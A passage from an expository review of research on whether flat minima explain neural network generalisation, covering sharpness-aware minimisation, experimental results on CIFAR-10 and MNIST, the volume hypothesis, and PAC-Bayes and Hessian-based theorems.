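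Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a small linear model, with each coefficient a product of two weights, in which the definition of sharpness that best predicts test accuracy depends on the data. With a suitable correction for rescaling, the average curvature at a solution reduces to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case curvature to the largest of them. Suppose the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) fit the data equally well. The first solution is flatter on average (1 against 2), and the second is flatter in the worst case (½ against 1). The first will do better on new data if the true answer depends on one input, and the second will do better if it depends equally on all four.

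They did not compare networks of different depth or width. The intuition behind flat minima is that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, so weights in a wide valley still have low test loss. This reasoning applies to two points on the same loss surface. Networks of different depth have different surfaces, so the intuition gives no reason to compare their sharpness, as step 4 does.

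### Training for flatness on purpose

A setting such as the learning rate can change both sharpness and test accuracy without either affecting the other, so correlations cannot show that flatness helps. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, comes closer to an experiment because it changes the training objective to favour flat regions. Each update has four steps:

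1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of examples at the current weights w.
2. Climb to w + ρ × g/|g|, a point at a small distance ρ in the uphill direction. This is roughly the highest point within that distance.
3. Compute the gradient there, on the same batch.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step with the gradient from the higher point.

SAM computes two gradients per update instead of one. In the one-weight example, climbing by ρ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 at the flat minimum and by 0.5 at the sharp one, so SAM's objective would be lower at a flat minimum with a loss of 0.1 than at a sharp one with a loss of zero.

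Away from a minimum, the highest loss nearby is approximately

loss + ρ × |g|

so SAM also favours weights at which the gradient is short. Because it works on one batch at a time, it discourages long batch gradients, much like the penalty that Geiping and colleagues added to full-batch training. An accuracy gain from SAM could come from this effect and not from lower curvature at the final minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite earlier work showing how important it is that SAM measures sharpness on a small subset of the training examples.

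Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, measured the accuracy and sharpness of 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM, weight decay and augmentation. Every method used the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of examples. One of their sharpness measures, relative flatness, is higher at sharper minima despite its name. The calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

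| Training method | Test accuracy | Train-test gap | Calibration error | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 28.1 points | 0.186 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 points | 0.108 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 points | 0.174 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 points | 0.096 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 points | 0.077 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 points | 0.014 | 4,971 |

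SAM raised accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation and by 2.2 points with it, and in both cases made the minimum sharper by this measure. Weight decay alone also made the minimum sharper but left accuracy about the same. On CIFAR-100, SAM again increased both accuracy and sharpness. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% but made the minimum slightly flatter. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes a network robust in the few directions it tests, while sharpness measured over more of the surface can still increase.

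Wen and colleagues (2023) argue that SAM does not necessarily find flatter minima. *Flatness and Generalization* describes a counterexample from the same work, in which some of the flattest networks that fit the data still fail on new examples. The task is XOR on lists of 1s and −1s. If a list has 100 entries, a neuron whose weights copy one training input gets a sum of 100 on that input and at most 98 on any other. With a threshold of 99, it responds to that example alone, so a network can store its answers one by one. Flatness therefore does not guarantee good test results, and SAM's success needs some further explanation.

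### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

The largest differences in the table come from augmentation, which made the minimum more than 80 times sharper and raised accuracy by 16.6 points. Mason-Williams and colleagues found similar results with VGG networks and vision transformers, and conclude that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. Keskar and colleagues found that augmentation made large-batch minima flatter, although they used a different measure.

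A simple task supports their view. They trained a small network to separate 100 points on two concentric circles, and moved the circles closer together in steps. The network classified every test point correctly each time, but the minimum became sharper as the gap between the circles narrowed. When the gap is narrow, smaller changes to the weights are enough to raise the loss, even if the boundary is correct. When they gave some of the points random labels, the minima were much sharper still, and test accuracy generally fell. Sharpness can come from memorised noise or from a fine distinction that the task requires.

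However, the comparison between plain and augmented networks is weakened because all the runs lasted equally long but did not fit the training data equally well. Adding the train-test gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of 100% for the plain network and 97.7% for the one trained with augmentation and SAM. Confidence alone lowers the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss looks very flat for a network that has memorised its data and become overconfident. The plain network also had the worst calibration error, which fits this explanation. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping every run at the same training loss, and Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it by putting the networks' output scores on a common scale.

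Part of the increase in sharpness may therefore come from lower confidence rather than a more complex function. The result is still evidence against using sharpness to choose between training recipes, since the flattest network in the table was also the least accurate. Within the plain recipe, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller train-test gaps, but they did not find this among networks trained with augmentation and SAM.

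Many measures change when the network's predictions hardly do. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check for this before they trust a measure. They trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST and tracked the path norm, which sums products of weights over all the paths through the network. With SGD on small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate cut it to about 0.1, and lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000, but test error barely changed.

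Their main experiments test a quantity that grows when random noise in the weights quickly spoils the fit. It is closely related to the largest Hessian eigenvalue and SAM's measure, which those experiments do not test. This quantity was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it was nearly the same for networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is by far the hardest of the three. A measure based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training labels ranked the three datasets correctly, but it ignores the optimiser, so it cannot help explain the large-batch gap.

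### Sharp minima that training rarely finds

That probability is the core of the volume hypothesis. If training behaves roughly like drawing weights at random until they fit the data, it will usually end in whichever kind of solution takes up the most space. If one minimum is 10% wider than another in every direction and the network has 100,000 weights, the wider one's volume is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Training would then almost always end in a wide minimum, and if flat minima generalise well, so would most trained networks. Earlier experiments on small versions of MNIST found that randomly drawn weights that fit the data do about as well on new digits as weights found by gradient descent.

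Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, asked what the hypothesis implies about the amount of training data. To estimate a hollow's volume, they moved away from the minimum in 500 random directions until the training loss reached 0.1, raised each distance to the power of the number of weights, and averaged the results. They scaled the steps to the size of the trained weights, as Li and colleagues did in their plots.

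They trained one network on 60 handwritten digits and another on 60,000, and measured both on the loss surface of the 60 digits alone. Both networks fit those digits, so both are minima on that surface. The network trained on 60 digits lay in a far larger low-loss region but classified only 67.5% of test digits correctly, against 97.7% for the other. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where a small convolutional network reached 23.0% test accuracy after training on 0.1% of the images and 75.5% after training on all of them. The better solution exists on the small data set's surface, but training on that data almost never finds it because its low-loss region is so small.

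Adding training data shrinks all the basins in the loss landscape. Large basins whose solutions generalise poorly shrink fastest or disappear, so the largest ones left contain the solutions that generalise well. On handwritten digits, the distance to the edge of the basin fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so a thousand times as much data reduced it to about 29% of its original value.

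Most sharp minima still seem to generalise poorly, though a few generalise very well. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled examples to the training set, the resulting minima were also small, and those networks did badly on new data. Adding even about 3% mislabelled examples made the minima noticeably smaller. For a fixed training set, small batches led to larger minima and better test accuracy, in line with Keskar and colleagues' results. SAM also led to larger minima, unlike in Mason-Williams and colleagues' measurements, but it raised test accuracy on MNIST only from 97.7% to 97.8%.

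The estimates are rough because, in a space with so many dimensions, the average depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances, and the method counts only the region that a straight line from the minimum can reach. On a spiral-shaped toy problem and on arithmetic modulo 97, the minima that training found were not always the largest. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima may together take up more volume than a few large ones, which could reconcile the hypothesis with these results but also makes it harder to refute.

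Researchers have also used modular arithmetic to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new examples. Han and colleagues linked this late improvement to relative flatness, although Opazo's tests weakened that evidence. Fan and colleagues found that the volume of the basin shrank steadily throughout training. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly moved, but the volume fell sharply and test accuracy rose steeply. The two studies measure different things, since relative flatness concerns a single layer and the volume depends on all the weights. But neither study alone can support a general claim that networks must move to flatter regions of the loss landscape before they generalise.

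### What theorems guarantee

The oldest guarantees for flat minima come from the PAC-Bayes framework, which bounds the average test error of a network whose weights receive random noise. In a simplified form, the bound is the average training error of the noisy networks plus about

√(|w|² / (4σ²n))

where |w| is the length of the weight vector, σ the size of the noise and n the number of training examples. A flat minimum tolerates more noise before its training error rises, so it allows a larger σ and a lower bound. With |w| = 10 and n = 50,000, the second term is 0.22 for σ = 0.1 and 2.2 for σ = 0.01. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so in the second case the bound is useless, but the network may still test perfectly well. The theorem promises that sufficiently flat networks do well and makes no prediction about sharp ones.

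A bound can also rank networks in the wrong order. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that classical bounds grow with the number of weights, whereas larger networks usually have smaller train-test gaps.

*Flatness and Generalization* proves a more specific result about networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data exactly. It measures sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and deals with rescaling directly. Take a ReLU neuron whose input weights have length 1 and whose output weight is a, with d random inputs. Multiplying its input weights by s and dividing its output weight by s makes the neuron's contribution to the sum

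s²/2 + a²d/(2s²)

This is smallest when s² = |a|√d, where it equals |a|√d, so no rescaling can bring the sum for the whole network below √d times the total size of its output weights. A network whose hidden neurons point in directions unrelated to the right answers can still fit the training data, but only with large output weights. For ReLU networks trained on n examples, the paper proves that the sharpness of such a solution is at least about √n times the lowest possible value, or 100 times for 10,000 examples. So although rescaling can make any good solution look sharp, as Dinh and colleagues showed, it cannot make these bad solutions look as flat as the flattest ones.

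A second theorem shows that the test loss of any solution whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the minimum approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of training data grows. This holds only under strict conditions. The inputs must be independent draws from a normal distribution, the answers must depend on only a few directions in the input, and a network of the same kind must be able to reproduce the rule almost exactly. When the network has a fixed number of neurons per example, the noise in the labels must also shrink faster than 1/n. The theorem does not cover the XOR counterexample because its inputs take only two values.

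In the paper's experiments, with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, the flattest solution generalised well in every case where the target was a sum over five directions. When the target depended on a single direction, the flattest solution generalised well with the other activation functions but not with the ReLU. The theorems concern only solutions close to the flattest possible, so they do not imply that the flatter of two ordinary networks will test better. They also cover only networks with one hidden layer, so they do not show how flatness relates to test accuracy as depth changes.
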